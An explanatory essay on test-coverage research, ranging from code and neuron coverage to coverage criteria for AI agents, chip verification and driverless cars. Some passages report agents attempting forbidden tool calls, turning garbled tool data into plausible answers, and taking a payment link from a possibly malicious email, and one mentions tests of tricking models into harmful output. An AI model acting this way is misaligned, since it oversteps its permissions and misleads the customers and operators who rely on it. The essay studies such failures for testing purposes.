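When they ignored suite size, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95 for every program. Among suites of the same size, it was usually low to moderate, which on their scale means below 0.7. The drop varied widely by program. For Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft Office files, τ fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. For Joda Time, a library for dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero.

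Statement, decision and modified condition coverage ranked the test suites in nearly the same order, so measuring the stricter criteria provided little new information. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but shouldn't be a quality target. They added that the MC/DC rule for aircraft may raise costs without necessarily raising quality.

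Inozemtseva and Holmes's remark about aircraft goes beyond what their data support. They measured modified condition coverage instead of MC/DC, and their random suites rarely came near the full coverage that the aviation rule requires. Some earlier studies had found that coverage began to matter only at very high levels, and Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that they could have missed such an effect.

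At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) reported a much stronger link in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*. They took the position of a developer who has one test suite and wants to know whether it is good enough. Of 1,254 open-source Java projects, 729 had tests. The main comparison used 232 of these, because the rest failed to build, ran too long or broke the measuring tools.

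Across those projects, statement coverage accounted for 94% of the variation in mutation scores when developers had written the tests, and 72% when a program had generated them. Branch coverage was a slightly worse predictor, and path coverage, which counts routes through the code, was worse still. Adding program size or complexity didn't improve the predictions. The 94% is probably too high because the researchers forced their fitted line through zero, but τ, which doesn't depend on that line, was also high at 0.82.

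Part of this link arises because a test can't catch a mutant in a line it never runs. If every line produced the same number of mutants, and running a mutant always exposed it, the mutation score would equal statement coverage. The fitted line comes close to this, with a predicted mutation score of about 70% at 80% statement coverage.

The two studies also differ in that one compared projects and the other compared random suites of 100 tests from a single program. Tests may cover a tenth of one project's code and nearly all of another's, so coverage easily separates the projects. The random suites are much more alike, which leaves fewer differences for coverage to measure.

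### The case against holding suite size constant

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, set out to resolve the contradiction. The team included Gopinath and Holmes, who had been on opposite sides of it. (Its first author is not the Chen who wrote on proportional sampling.)

The first objection is that developers write tests to try a new feature or expose a bug, not to reach a particular number. The number depends on those goals and on style, since one programmer may put into a single test what another spreads over ten. An experiment that draws 100 tests at random from a pool therefore doesn't reflect how people or test-generating tools build suites.

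They also argue that it makes little sense to ask whether size or coverage explains the faults caught. The two rise together, so holding one constant weakens the observed link between the other and the faults caught. Size might be the true cause, with coverage as a by-product. But a developer might equally write tests to cover more code, which makes the suite larger and catches more faults. In that case, holding size constant removes much of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. The correlations alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

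A further problem arises when the outcome is whether a suite catches one particular fault, as in a 2018 experiment by Papadakis and colleagues that compared random suites' mutation scores with their success on real faults. A correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a continuous score can't reach 1. The highest possible value is about 0.8 when half the suites catch the fault and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. For example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests caught one fault in the Closure compiler, so a random tenth of the tests would catch it 91% of the time. Even a perfect link with the mutation score would then have given a correlation of only 0.56, which most readers would call moderate.

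This ceiling doesn't explain Inozemtseva and Holmes's result, because they measured the share of thousands of mutants that each suite caught. However, the objections to random suites of fixed size apply to their study.

Chen and colleagues then ran a comparison that accounted for test suite size without fixing it in advance. They used 231 real faults in Java programs and the tests developers had written for those programs. For each fault, they went through the tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered new code. They repeated this 100 times, and did the same with a rule that kept a test only if it caught a new mutant. At every step, they compared the growing suite with an equal number of randomly chosen tests.

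Choosing tests by coverage and choosing them by mutants both beat random selection. Coverage did as well as mutants, or better, until the suite had covered everything the available tests could reach. After that, mutants could still be used to choose more tests, so the most effective procedure was to use coverage first and then mutants. Google's developers already work in a similar way.

Random selection did worse here than in Hamlet and Taylor's models of partition testing. A likely reason is that many tests in a developer's collection run the same code, so random selection often picks redundant tests. The experiment was also easier than real testing, because each collection already contained at least one test that caught the fault. It therefore shows which rule chooses better from existing tests, but not whether someone who writes new tests to reach a coverage target will think of one that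 catches the fault.

Coverage was a poor guide to which tests a developer could safely delete. When the researchers removed as many tests as they could while keeping full coverage, many suites no longer caught the fault. Most suites that they reduced by the mutation rule still caught it.

### What an uncovered line reveals

A gap in coverage can reveal a serious fault. In Apple's code for secure connections, someone accidentally duplicated a `goto fail` line. The second copy made the program skip the step that verifies a server's signature, so no test could run that step. A report of uncovered lines would have included it, although Groce and colleagues suspect that busy testers might have dismissed the gap as a case awkward to test.

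Coverage would not have helped find Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used security library OpenSSL. OpenSSL accepted a message that included a stated length and copied that many bytes into the reply without checking the message's actual length. An attacker could overstate the length and receive whatever was next in memory, including passwords. Tests could run every line and branch of this code without exposing the fault, because the fault was a missing check.

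Groce and colleagues also doubt that results about mutants carry over to real faults. Mutants are spread fairly evenly, with at least one for most statements, which suits statement coverage very well, but real faults may cluster in difficult places. To get some evidence on real faults, they analysed 192 test suites for each of two versions of Mozilla's JavaScript engine, using an automatic generator that ran for thirty minutes per suite.

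Suites with higher branch coverage found somewhat more faults, with ordinary correlations of 0.31 and 0.36 for the two versions. But half the suites came from an improved generator that tended to achieve both higher coverage and more faults. When each generator was analyzed separately, the correlation disappeared in three of the four groups. Coverage could identify the better generator, but differences between suites from the same generator were mostly luck. Someone testing a refund agent therefore has reason to use coverage to compare two ways of writing tasks, but to ignore small differences between batches written the same way.

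### Faults caught and failures in use

Most coverage experiments count every fault equally, however often users would encounter it. Miranda and Bertolino (2017), in *An assessment of operational coverage…*, instead compared coverage with the chance of failure in use. They used versions of the Unix tools grep, gzip and sed with planted faults. For each tool, they invented 500 usage patterns and drew tests in the proportions each pattern specified.

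After every test they calculated the coverage so far and the probability that the next test would pass. The average τ between the two was 0.38 to 0.41, depending on the type of coverage. They then weighted the code by how often it ran under the operational profile. The most-used third counted nine times as much as the least-used third, and the middle third counted three times as much. This raised the average τ to between 0.42 and 0.46, a modest gain given that the method requires knowing the operational profile.

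Even with a much stronger correlation, a tester could not convert a coverage figure into a failure rate. In a second experiment, Miranda and Bertolino selected tests to cover as many branches as possible. The resulting suites covered an average of 32% of the branches in both grep and sed, but the chance that the next test would fail was 2.7% for grep and 0.2% for sed, a thirteenfold difference. These numbers rest on only 14 detectable faults, all artificial, so the exact ratio means little. But a tester could not have told from the coverage figures that grep was so much less reliable than sed.

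### Coverage inside a neural network

An agent's rule for damaged items may be a paragraph of policy that the model reads, rather than code. The model runs essentially the same code whether it grants or refuses the refund, so line coverage can show which parts of the harness the tests have used, but not which of the model's behaviours they have tried.

*DeepXplore* (2017), a paper by Pei and colleagues, proposed measuring test coverage by counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is a small unit of a neural network that produces a number for every input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three different networks. Pei and colleagues argued that neuron coverage measured the thoroughness of tests much better than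 code coverage did.

Many variants of neuron coverage followed. Some divide each neuron's usual range of values into sections and count the sections that the tests reach, while others count the neurons whose values go outside the range seen in training. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) includes a version of MC/DC. All of these metrics are modelled on code coverage but lack its clearest benefit, which is that a programmer can read an uncovered line and work out which input would run it. It is seldom possible to tell from an inactive neuron what kind of customer request is missing from the tests.

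*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) was an early criticism of coverage criteria for neural networks. It reported a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, which is a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters the input.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran a more direct test on language models. They took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made small changes to the wording, only some of which led the model to a wrong answer. In one pair of questions about medicine, misspelling "How" as "Htow" was harmless, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" made the model judge two different questions to be equivalent. If neuron coverage reveals errors, the inputs that caused wrong answers should add clearly more coverage than the harmless ones.

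Changes that caused errors added about 0.3 percentage points more coverage on average than harmless changes. For one family of models, harmless changes raised the share of neurons pushed outside their training range by 19.3 points, and changes that caused errors raised it by 19.8. Nearly all the new coverage came from the inputs being new. On the loosest setting, the model BERT reached 100% neuron coverage on the 5,000 inputs it got right, so thousands of inputs it got wrong could not add any coverage.

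Coverage did better as a measure of variety, generally rising when Ren and colleagues used more varied inputs or balanced the categories more evenly. Using coverage to guide the search for inputs that cause errors increased the number found by less than 5%. The models tested date from 2018 to 2023 and are small compared with those that run agents today, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. The method also needs access to a model's internal values, which a retailer that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

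Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most neurons have nothing to do with the behaviour being tested and only add noise. Their alternative to neuron coverage is meant for tests of whether users can trick a model into producing harmful content. They feed the model a small set of harmful prompts, find the main directions in which its internal state varies across them, and treat those directions as safety concepts. A test suite gains coverage by activating these concepts, alone and in combination. Repeated or harmless prompts should add little coverage, and in their experiments the measure distinguished such prompts from effective attacks, which neuron coverage failed to do. As with any coverage list, though, the concepts may leave out kinds of harm that were absent from the starting prompts.

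## Coverage criteria built for AI agents

Line coverage can be the same whether the refund agent refunds the right order or the wrong one, because the model chooses the order and the harness only carries out the refund. A coverage criterion for agents therefore needs to count items other than lines of code.

Researchers have proposed several kinds of item for coverage criteria to count, but none has become standard. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, report that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. Developers pick edge cases from their knowledge of the field, sample recorded runs, group similar queries or settle on a failure rate they can accept. These choices vary between projects, which makes test suites hard to compare. Huo and colleagues want criteria that count patterns of tool use, states of the agent's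 memory and routes through a task, and that allow for an agent acting differently each time.

For each proposal, it matters whether suites with higher coverage caught more faults and where the list of items came from. Unlike a list drawn from the agent's design, a list drawn from deployment could include situations that the designers never considered.

### Code that handles the model's output

Code coverage remains useful for the part of the harness that handles the model's output. The model may write the refund amount as "64 dollars" when the tool expects a number, or request a tool that doesn't exist, and the harness needs code for each case. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how well developers test this code in ten popular open-source agents. Their analysis finds every point where the program calls a model, then traces the output and marks each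 line that uses it or runs only because of it.

On average, this model-dependent code made up 22% of an agent's lines and 32% of its branches. The developers' tests ran 44% of those lines and 41% of those branches. Line coverage ranged from 5% in RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, to 93% in the coding agent Kimi Code. Xiong and colleagues found that Kimi Code's developers had built reusable test helpers, including fake models that return scripted replies, which make it easy to test unusual replies.

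They also examined 700 randomly chosen decisions in this code. Tests tried every outcome of 26% of the decisions and no outcome of 50%. Decisions about tool requests were fully tested most often, at 38%, probably because a tool's definition states which inputs it accepts. Decisions that coordinate the steps of a task were fully tested least often, at 14%. These depend on earlier events in the run, which are harder to set up in a test.

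The tests caught an average of 34% of the mutants planted in model-dependent code. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and tests ran about 26% without detecting the change. Agents with higher coverage almost always had higher mutation scores, with only one of the 45 pairs of agents breaking the pattern (Kendall's τ = 0.96). This correlation across agents, like the similar one Gopinath and colleagues found across Java projects, doesn't show that raising coverage within one agent's test suite would expose more real bugs.

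Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for uncovered code. It raised line coverage of model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points. It also found 43 of 250 past bugs that the projects' own tests had missed. Two general-purpose test generators, one for each programming language, together found 2. In recent versions of the agents, HarnessTester found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.

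These results compare test generators and don't isolate the effect of coverage. For the past bugs, the researchers gave every generator the function or class that contained the bug, so the generators didn't have to find the right code. HarnessTester also receives guidance about what each part of a harness requires from the others, such as which fields a tool request must contain. A version without that guidance found only 15 of the past bugs.

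One of the new bugs shows how a function can fail even when tests cover all of it. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, masks passwords and other secrets before it saves a record of its actions. When its code processes a list, it masks any text, sends any dictionary (a set of named values) to another function, and leaves everything else unchanged. A test using a list that contains text, a dictionary and a number would exercise all three outcomes and pass. But the code also left any list inside another list unchanged, so it saved passwords in the inner list in readable form.

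Tests like these usually replace the model with prepared replies. They can show that the harness handles a malformed refund request, but not how often the model sends one or whether it chooses the right order. The list of items to cover comes entirely from the code.

### Agents, tools and hand-offs

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) derives its coverage items from how developers connect agents and tools. The method applies to workflows in which several agents share the work. Each agent may use certain tools, and some can hand the conversation to other agents. A program extracts these relations from the source code and represents them as a graph. Its nodes are the agents and tools, and its edges represent allowed tool use, forbidden tool use and hand-offs.

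The main example is an airline customer service workflow from sample code published by OpenAI. A triage agent with no tools receives each message. It can hand the customer to an FAQ agent, which may look up answers, or to a seat-booking agent, which may change a seat. Both can hand the conversation back. This small workflow gives 13 coverage items under four criteria.

| Criterion | What the tests must show | Items in the airline example |
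|---|---|---|
| Agents | Every agent takes part in some run | 3: triage, FAQ and seat booking |
| Allowed tools | Every agent uses each tool it may use | 2: FAQ agent looks up an answer; seat-booking agent changes a seat |
| Forbidden tools | A test puts each ban on an agent using a tool under pressure | 4: triage agent with either tool; FAQ agent with seat changes; seat-booking agent with answer lookup |
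| Hand-offs | Every hand-off happens | 4: triage to each of the other two, and each of them back |

For each criterion,

coverage = items that at least one test exercised / all items on the list

and an empty list counts as fully covered. Only agents that a conversation can reach from the starting point are on the list. A customer who asks for a window seat can cover four items at once, namely the triage agent, the seat-booking agent, the hand-off between them and the seat-changing tool. If a suite exercises both allowed tools but only three of the hand-offs, it has 100% coverage on the one criterion and 75% on the other.

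To cover a forbidden tool, Kahani and Bagherzadeh require a test that provokes the forbidden call, for instance with a message that gives the FAQ agent a reason to change a seat. The record of the run must then contain evidence that the ban was tested, such as an attempted call, a refusal or a block by the harness. The absence of a forbidden call isn't enough, because the agent may have had no reason to make one. If a customer only asks about baggage, for example, the test doesn't show whether the FAQ agent would obey a ban on changing seats.

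### What it takes to exercise an item

In the experiments, a language model wrote a user message for each item without naming the target tool or agent. If the run didn't produce the required evidence, the model was shown what had happened and tried again, up to five times. The agents ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, and used mock tools.

One item required a general assistant to hand the user over to a Spanish-speaking one. The first three messages asked for help in Spanish, and the assistant answered them itself. The fourth asked to be connected with someone who could assist in Spanish, so the assistant made the hand-off and the item counted as covered. But the workflow calls for this hand-off when the user prefers Spanish, and the third message had already said the user was more comfortable in Spanish. A test for faults might have recorded a failure at that point, but when the goal is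 coverage, the attempt is discarded and the message reworded.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran the method on ten workflows and report in their summary that the tests exercised 54 of 75 allowed-tool items and 36 of 48 hand-offs. With the 49 agents and 248 forbidden pairs, that would make 420 items, but the stated total is 403. The results for the individual workflows contain 65 allowed-tool items and 41 hand-offs, which bring the total to 403. On that count, the tests exercised 45 allowed-tool items (69%) and 31 hand-offs (76%), close to the 72% and 75% in the summary.

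Of the 20 missed allowed-tool items, 11 came from a single investment workflow. Many of these were hand-offs that the extraction program had wrongly listed as tools, and the test software couldn't call them. Like unreachable code, they lower the coverage score in a way that more testing can't fix. Elsewhere, most misses involved agents with overlapping roles or agents several hand-offs away from the start.

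Agents attempted a forbidden call for 23 of the 248 forbidden pairs (9%), with at least one attempt in six of the ten workflows. This percentage is hard to interpret as coverage because the experiment counted only attempted calls, although the definition also accepts refusals and blocks as evidence. A suite could therefore reach 100% only if agents attempted a forbidden call for every pair. For the other 225 pairs, the agents may have declined to make the call, or the messages may never have given them a reason to make it.

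An agent can attempt a forbidden action even when the published count is zero. The result for the airline workflow is 0 of 4, but during the test aimed at the seat-booking agent, the triage agent tried to use the answer lookup, which is forbidden to it as well. This attempt was not counted because the test was aimed at a different pair.

In all ten workflows, the allowed and forbidden pairs add up to the number of agents times the number of tools, so "forbidden" simply means that a tool isn't on an agent's list. The 248 forbidden pairs are therefore not necessarily bans that someone wrote. One workflow with twelve agents and twelve tools supplies 132 of them. If the real program never offers an agent a forbidden tool, an attempted call in the test shows a tendency to overstep, but not necessarily something that could happen in use.

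Kahani and Bagherzadeh did not test whether suites with higher coverage catch more faults. They propose doing so by changing the workflow, for example by removing a ban or redirecting a hand-off, and checking whether the tests detect the change. They did make the airline's two tools return errors or garbled data. In all four cases, the agent tried the tool, the run didn't crash and the customer never saw the raw error. But the agent sometimes turned garbled data into a plausible answer, and the test passed because it didn't check whether the answer was true.

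All the items on such a list come from the agents' design. In the refund shop, a single refund request for a cracked kettle covers the refund tool, whatever other customers ask for. Gift recipients need the same tools as everyone else, so nothing on the list would lead a tester to include them.

### Five measures from recorded runs

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five measures for a single agent, each between 0 and 1. The right-hand column applies them to an invented test suite for the refund agent.

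| Measure | Formula | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | tools used / tools available | 4 / 5 = 0.80 |
| Paths | different paths seen / estimated number of possible paths | 40 / 60 = 0.67 |
| States | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where *s* is the number of different states seen | 1 − e^(−50/50) = 0.63 |
| Boundaries | extreme input values tried / extreme input values listed | 6 / 12 = 0.50 |
| Models | models tested / models the developers want to support | 1 / 2 = 0.50 |

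The overall score is the geometric mean of the five numbers (the fifth root of their product), which here is 0.61. A zero on any measure makes the overall score zero, so a high score for tools can't make up for never trying an extreme value. For the refund tool, extreme values might be a refund of zero and the largest refund the tool accepts.

A path is the sequence of actions and tool calls in a run. Nobody can list every possible path, so Bhardwaj estimates the total with a formula from ecology called Chao1:

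estimated paths = d + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where *d* is the number of different paths seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If the refund tests produce 40 paths, of which 20 occur once and 10 occur twice, the estimate is 40 + 400/20 = 60.

Chao1 estimates how many kinds are missing, while the related method that Böhme used for fuzzing estimates the chance that the next run will be of a missing kind. If the 40 paths came from 200 runs, a third of all paths are missing, but the chance that the next run takes a new one is only about 20/200, or 10%. The 10% is more useful for a claim about how often an agent fails.

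Path coverage can also fall when the tests improve. If one more run follows a new path, *d* becomes 41 and f₁ becomes 21. The estimated total rises to 63, and coverage drops from 0.67 to 0.65. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and shows that the effect shrinks as the number of observed paths grows.

States have no natural total either. A state is a simplified description of the agent's position in its task, the information it holds and the recent conversation. The score depends heavily on the constant λ, which is the number of states that the developers expect. Fifty observed states give a score of 0.63 if λ is 50 but 0.39 if λ is 100. Bhardwaj concedes that developers need to test the agent to set λ, which they then use to judge the testing.

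*AgentAssay* states that suites with higher coverage on all five measures can be expected to find at least as many faults, and cites an experiment as support. The experiment consisted of 5,250 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The published results cover the length, cost and speed of the runs, and whether the software recorded and analysed them correctly, but they don't compare coverage with faults found.

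A further experiment tested more efficient ways to detect that an agent has changed. Stopping as soon as the evidence was sufficient cut the number of trials from 100 to 22. Comparing profiles of the runs, which covered features such as tool use, number of steps and cost, detected changes in behaviour with a reported probability of 86%, while comparing pass rates detected none. But the agents passed every trial, so the pass rate never dropped, and the changes in the profiles weren't known faults.

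Bhardwaj says experiments with planted faults are in preparation. The framework already defines suitable mutants, such as an agent with one instruction missing from its prompt or one tool removed. Because an agent's results vary even without a planted fault, a test suite catches a mutant only if its results differ from the original agent's by more than chance would explain. Those mutants could be used to make the missing comparison between coverage and faults.

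The tools, boundaries and models on these lists come from the agent's design, but the paths and states come from its behaviour. Developers can compute coverage from stored records of real use without running the agent again, so they could add paths from deployment to the list. For example, a retailer could collect the paths that real conversations took and count how many the sandbox tests also took. This would reveal paths that customers take but the tests miss, but it wouldn't distinguish a 64-dollar refund from a 640-dollar one if both runs took the same path.

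### Sentences of the instructions as items

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) uses written requirements as the items to cover, in order to catch missing checks, which code coverage doesn't detect. The method tests programs that a language model writes from a description. It doesn't test agents, but an agent's written policy could supply the items in the same way.

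One example is a function that averages the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, rounds the result and converts it to binary. If *n* is greater than *m*, it should return −1. Suppose the language model writes code that leaves out the −1 case. Two ordinary tests then run every line of the program. A test with *n* greater than *m* exposes the fault, but it looks redundant because it adds no code coverage. With prompt coverage, the sentence about −1 remains uncovered until someone writes that test.

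To decide which sentences a test covers, Tambon and colleagues ask a language model whether the test follows from the description and measure the probability of the answer "yes". They then temporarily adjust the model's internal weights to give one sentence more influence, and measure again. If the probability of "yes" rises enough, the test counts as covering that sentence.

Tests written to raise prompt coverage revealed 49% and 57% of the faults in two collections of programming tasks, compared with 18% and 24% for tests written to raise code coverage. Among test suites of the same size, higher prompt coverage was also associated with more detected faults, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes had found code coverage to be a poor predictor in that comparison. This is better evidence about fault detection than exists for any of the agent criteria, but it comes from programming exercises with definite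 right answers.

For the refund agent, a policy sentence forbidding a second refund on the same order would become a coverage item even if the rule appeared in none of the agent's tools or code. Testing each sentence would still leave out combinations, such as a damaged product bought with a gift card. Chip designers list such combinations as separate items. It would also leave out anything the policy's author hadn't thought of.

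### Unsafe behaviour missing from benchmarks

A retailer concerned about harm can't consult a complete list of the ways an agent could misuse its tools, because none exists. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much existing safety benchmarks leave out. Their method, SafeAudit, counts an unsafe case as new if the precautions an agent would learn from a benchmark don't prevent it.

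A language model first turns each benchmark case into a specific safety rule, such as confirming the recipient whenever a search finds several people with the same name. The researchers reduce these rules to a small set that still handles the benchmark's own cases. Another language model then generates new cases for the same tools. It starts with chains of tool calls that could go wrong when the agent looks something up, acts on it or checks the result, then adds realistic users, such as a startup's finance chief running payroll.

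The researchers run the agent on 500 of these cases and add the safety rules to its instructions one at a time. After each addition, they rerun the cases that are still unsafe and drop any that a judge model now considers safe. At the end,

uncovered rate = cases still unsafe under all the rules / all cases generated

In one surviving case, the agent was supposed to reply to an invoice email and use the payment link from that email. It replied to the right email but took the link from another, possibly malicious one. A record of which tools it called would have looked normal.

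Across three benchmarks, twelve environments and three models, the uncovered rate ranged from 5.6% to 78%. Chen and colleagues summarise the rate as more than 20%. The average is about 31%, but 17 of the 36 environment and model combinations are below 20%, including all those from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests.

The uncovered rate also depends on the agent being tested. In the email environment of the benchmark AgentSafetyBench, it was 56% for GPT-4o mini and 10% for the much stronger GPT-5. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates to its safety training and its ability to apply the rules to new situations. The benchmark had the same gaps for both agents, so the uncovered rate partly measures how well an agent generalises from rules.

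The choice of judge also affects the figure. When GPT-4.1 replaced the usual judge, the rate for GPT-4o mini on email fell from 56% to 46%. A case leaves the pool the first time the judge labels it safe, so the method can miss behaviour that is dangerous only some of the time. If an agent acted unsafely in 80% of runs regardless of the rules, only about 11% of such cases would remain after ten rounds.

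SafeAudit is good at finding unsafe behaviour, with a higher uncovered rate than both other case generators in 31 of the 36 combinations. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a benchmark with a lower uncovered rate catches more of the failures that occur in use. The cases come from the agent's tools and a language model's predictions about users, so their proportions don't measure how often real customers would cause the same problems. The cases are better suited to the targeted search for serious faults that Hamlet and Taylor recommended.

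## Scenario coverage in chip design and automated driving

An agent can handle damaged items, late returns and gift cards correctly one at a time but mishandle a request that combines them. Chip designers and makers of driverless cars have found ways to list such combinations and keep the lists short enough to test.

### Ticking off events in a simulated chip

Chip designers test a design in simulation before sending it to a factory, because they can't change a finished chip the way programmers change code. Suppose a chip contains a small buffer that holds data until another part is ready for it. The engineers decide that the tests must cover a read request, a write request, and both at once, each with the buffer empty, partly full and full, which makes nine combinations. Engineers call such a list a coverage model, and functional coverage is the share of the list that the tests have exercised.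 Unlike line coverage, which depends on how the design is written, functional coverage reflects what the engineers think could matter.

Engineers use a program to generate long random sequences of requests, constrained to legal ones, rather than writing nine separate tests. A monitor records each combination when it occurs. If the random traffic reads more often than it writes, the buffer may never fill up, leaving three combinations untested. The engineers then raise the share of writes or write a test by hand. They reach "coverage closure" when every combination has been recorded. Closure and the rate at which new bugs appear are both key to deciding when to send a design to manufacture, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Intelligent Coverage Optimization*.

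Even when all nine situations have been ticked off, the chip can still have a bug that appears only when it resets while the buffer is full, because nobody put resets on the list. It can also have a bug that needs a particular order of events, such as a write straight after the buffer empties. A tick, like a covered line of code, records only that a situation occurred, so a separate check has to compare the chip's output with the right answer.

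Marwah and Mishra (2014), in *Bug hunting SoC designs to achieve full functional coverage closure*, write that random and hand-written tests together can result in a "100% verified design". That claim is too strong because, as *Coverage closure isn't done when the number hits 100%* (2026) points out, the percentage measures how much of their own model the engineers have exercised. Coverage can therefore reach 100% even if the model omits the situation that breaks the chip. Bugs do get past this process, and Siemens' *Conclusion*, a post on a 2020 survey of chip verification, has a separate analysis of non-trivial bugs that escaped into production.

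### Pairs and triples instead of every combination

Nine combinations are easy to test, but the number grows very quickly. If a retailer describes each refund request by ten conditions (payment method, state of the item, days since delivery and so on) and each condition has four possible values, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible requests. Combinatorial testing avoids testing them all by requiring only that every pair of values, or every triple, appears together in at least one test.

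For *k* conditions with *v* values each, the number of combinations of size *t* is

C(k, t) × vᵗ

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose *t* conditions from *k*. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair of conditions can take 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 720 pairs to cover. They form 120 triples, each with 64 possible settings, which makes 7,680.

The number of tests is much smaller, because one test covers many combinations at once. One refund conversation sets all ten conditions and therefore covers 45 pairs, so covering all 720 pairs takes at least 16 tests (720 ÷ 45).

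| Size of combination | Combinations to cover | Fewest conceivable tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 |
| 10 (everything) | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Tests usually repeat some combinations, so Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, suggest multiplying the minimum number of tests by two or three. A retailer could then cover every pair with about 50 conversations and every triple with about 200.

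Random choice does fairly well here, as it did against partition testing. If every value is equally likely, 48 random tests miss any given pair with probability (15/16)⁴⁸, or 4.5%, so they would miss about 32 of the 720 pairs. Customers don't choose values evenly, though, so a random sample of their requests would miss many more of the rare pairs.

### How many conditions a failure needs

Covering pairs of settings is worthwhile only if some failures depend on pairs. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a medical device that failed when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. Either setting alone was harmless. A test suite that covered all pairs would have exposed this fault, provided it included a flow rate below that threshold.

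Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied how many conditions it takes to trigger real software failures. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. An earlier review had found 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 of which had enough detail to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of those 109 flaws. Three flaws involved more than two conditions, and the most complicated involved four. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none required more than six.

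These figures are the basis of what NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the interaction rule. If no failure involves more than *t* factors, then testing all combinations of *t* factors is in a sense as good as testing everything. The NIST page recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance. It cites studies in which this found every fault that exhaustive testing found, but says there is no guarantee. This is the best argument for combinatorial coverage because it is based on how real systems have failed, not only on what a designer thought worth listing.

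The evidence is incomplete because two thirds of the device recalls lacked the detail needed to count the conditions behind each failure, and descriptions may well be worst for failures with many causes. Pairwise testing was also less effective on the software that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help, a system that resembles an agent. The tests found over 80% of the bugs in two categories of planning error but only about half of those in the planner's engine and interface.

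The choice of values to test matters as much as the choice of combinations. The Ariane 5 rocket failed because of a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4's. A test suite could cover every combination of Ariane 4's speeds and still miss the speed that caused the failure. For quantities such as speed, testers have to divide the range into classes, so they face Hamlet and Taylor's problem of homogeneity.

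Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. Agents depend on such sequences, since each tool result and customer message changes what an agent does next. An agent may also fail on a combination only some of the time. If it mishandles a particular triple 20% of the time it occurs, a 200-test suite that contains the triple three times has about an even chance of showing the fault.

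### The written domain of a driverless car

A carmaker has to decide which conditions to list before it can combine them. Standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include weather, place, time of day and features of the road or traffic. One car's domain might be motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 130 km/h. ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for describing an ODD, and ISO 34504 lists tags for labelling test scenarios to match.

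The operational design domain describes the conditions the designers intended the car to handle. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) distinguish it from the target operational domain, the conditions the car will actually meet, which can include snow that starts halfway along a motorway. They leave to future research how to measure how much of the target domain the design domain covers, so tests could cover the design domain perfectly and still miss conditions on the car's route. It is a separate question whether anyone can write such a domain for an AI agent.

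Test engineers commonly turn a domain into tests in three steps. They first write a functional scenario, which describes a situation in words, for example "another car cuts in front of the automated car on a motorway". They then write a logical scenario, which gives a range for each quantity that can vary. The automated car might travel at 80 to 130 km/h, the gap might be 5 to 50 metres, and the other car might be up to 40 km/h slower. Finally, they pick one value from each range, such as 110 km/h, 20 metres and 15 km/h slower, to get a concrete scenario that a simulator can run.

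Each step brings back a difficulty from the theory of partitions. If the engineers use increments of 5 km/h and 5 metres, this logical scenario produces 990 concrete tests. Halving the increments produces 6,783. The tests also vary widely in difficulty. With a gap of 50 metres and a speed difference of 5 km/h, the automated car has 36 seconds before it would hit the other car. With 5 metres and 40 km/h, it has less than half a second. The engineers could truthfully report "cut-in" as covered after running only easy tests.

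### Measuring a scenario database

Since there are practically infinitely many concrete scenarios, a percentage of them would mean nothing. De Gelder and colleagues therefore count categories of scenario, such as "cut-in", and tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane". Let N(L, C) be the number of recorded scenarios in category C that have tag L. With *n* as the number of examples wanted for every combination,

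coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

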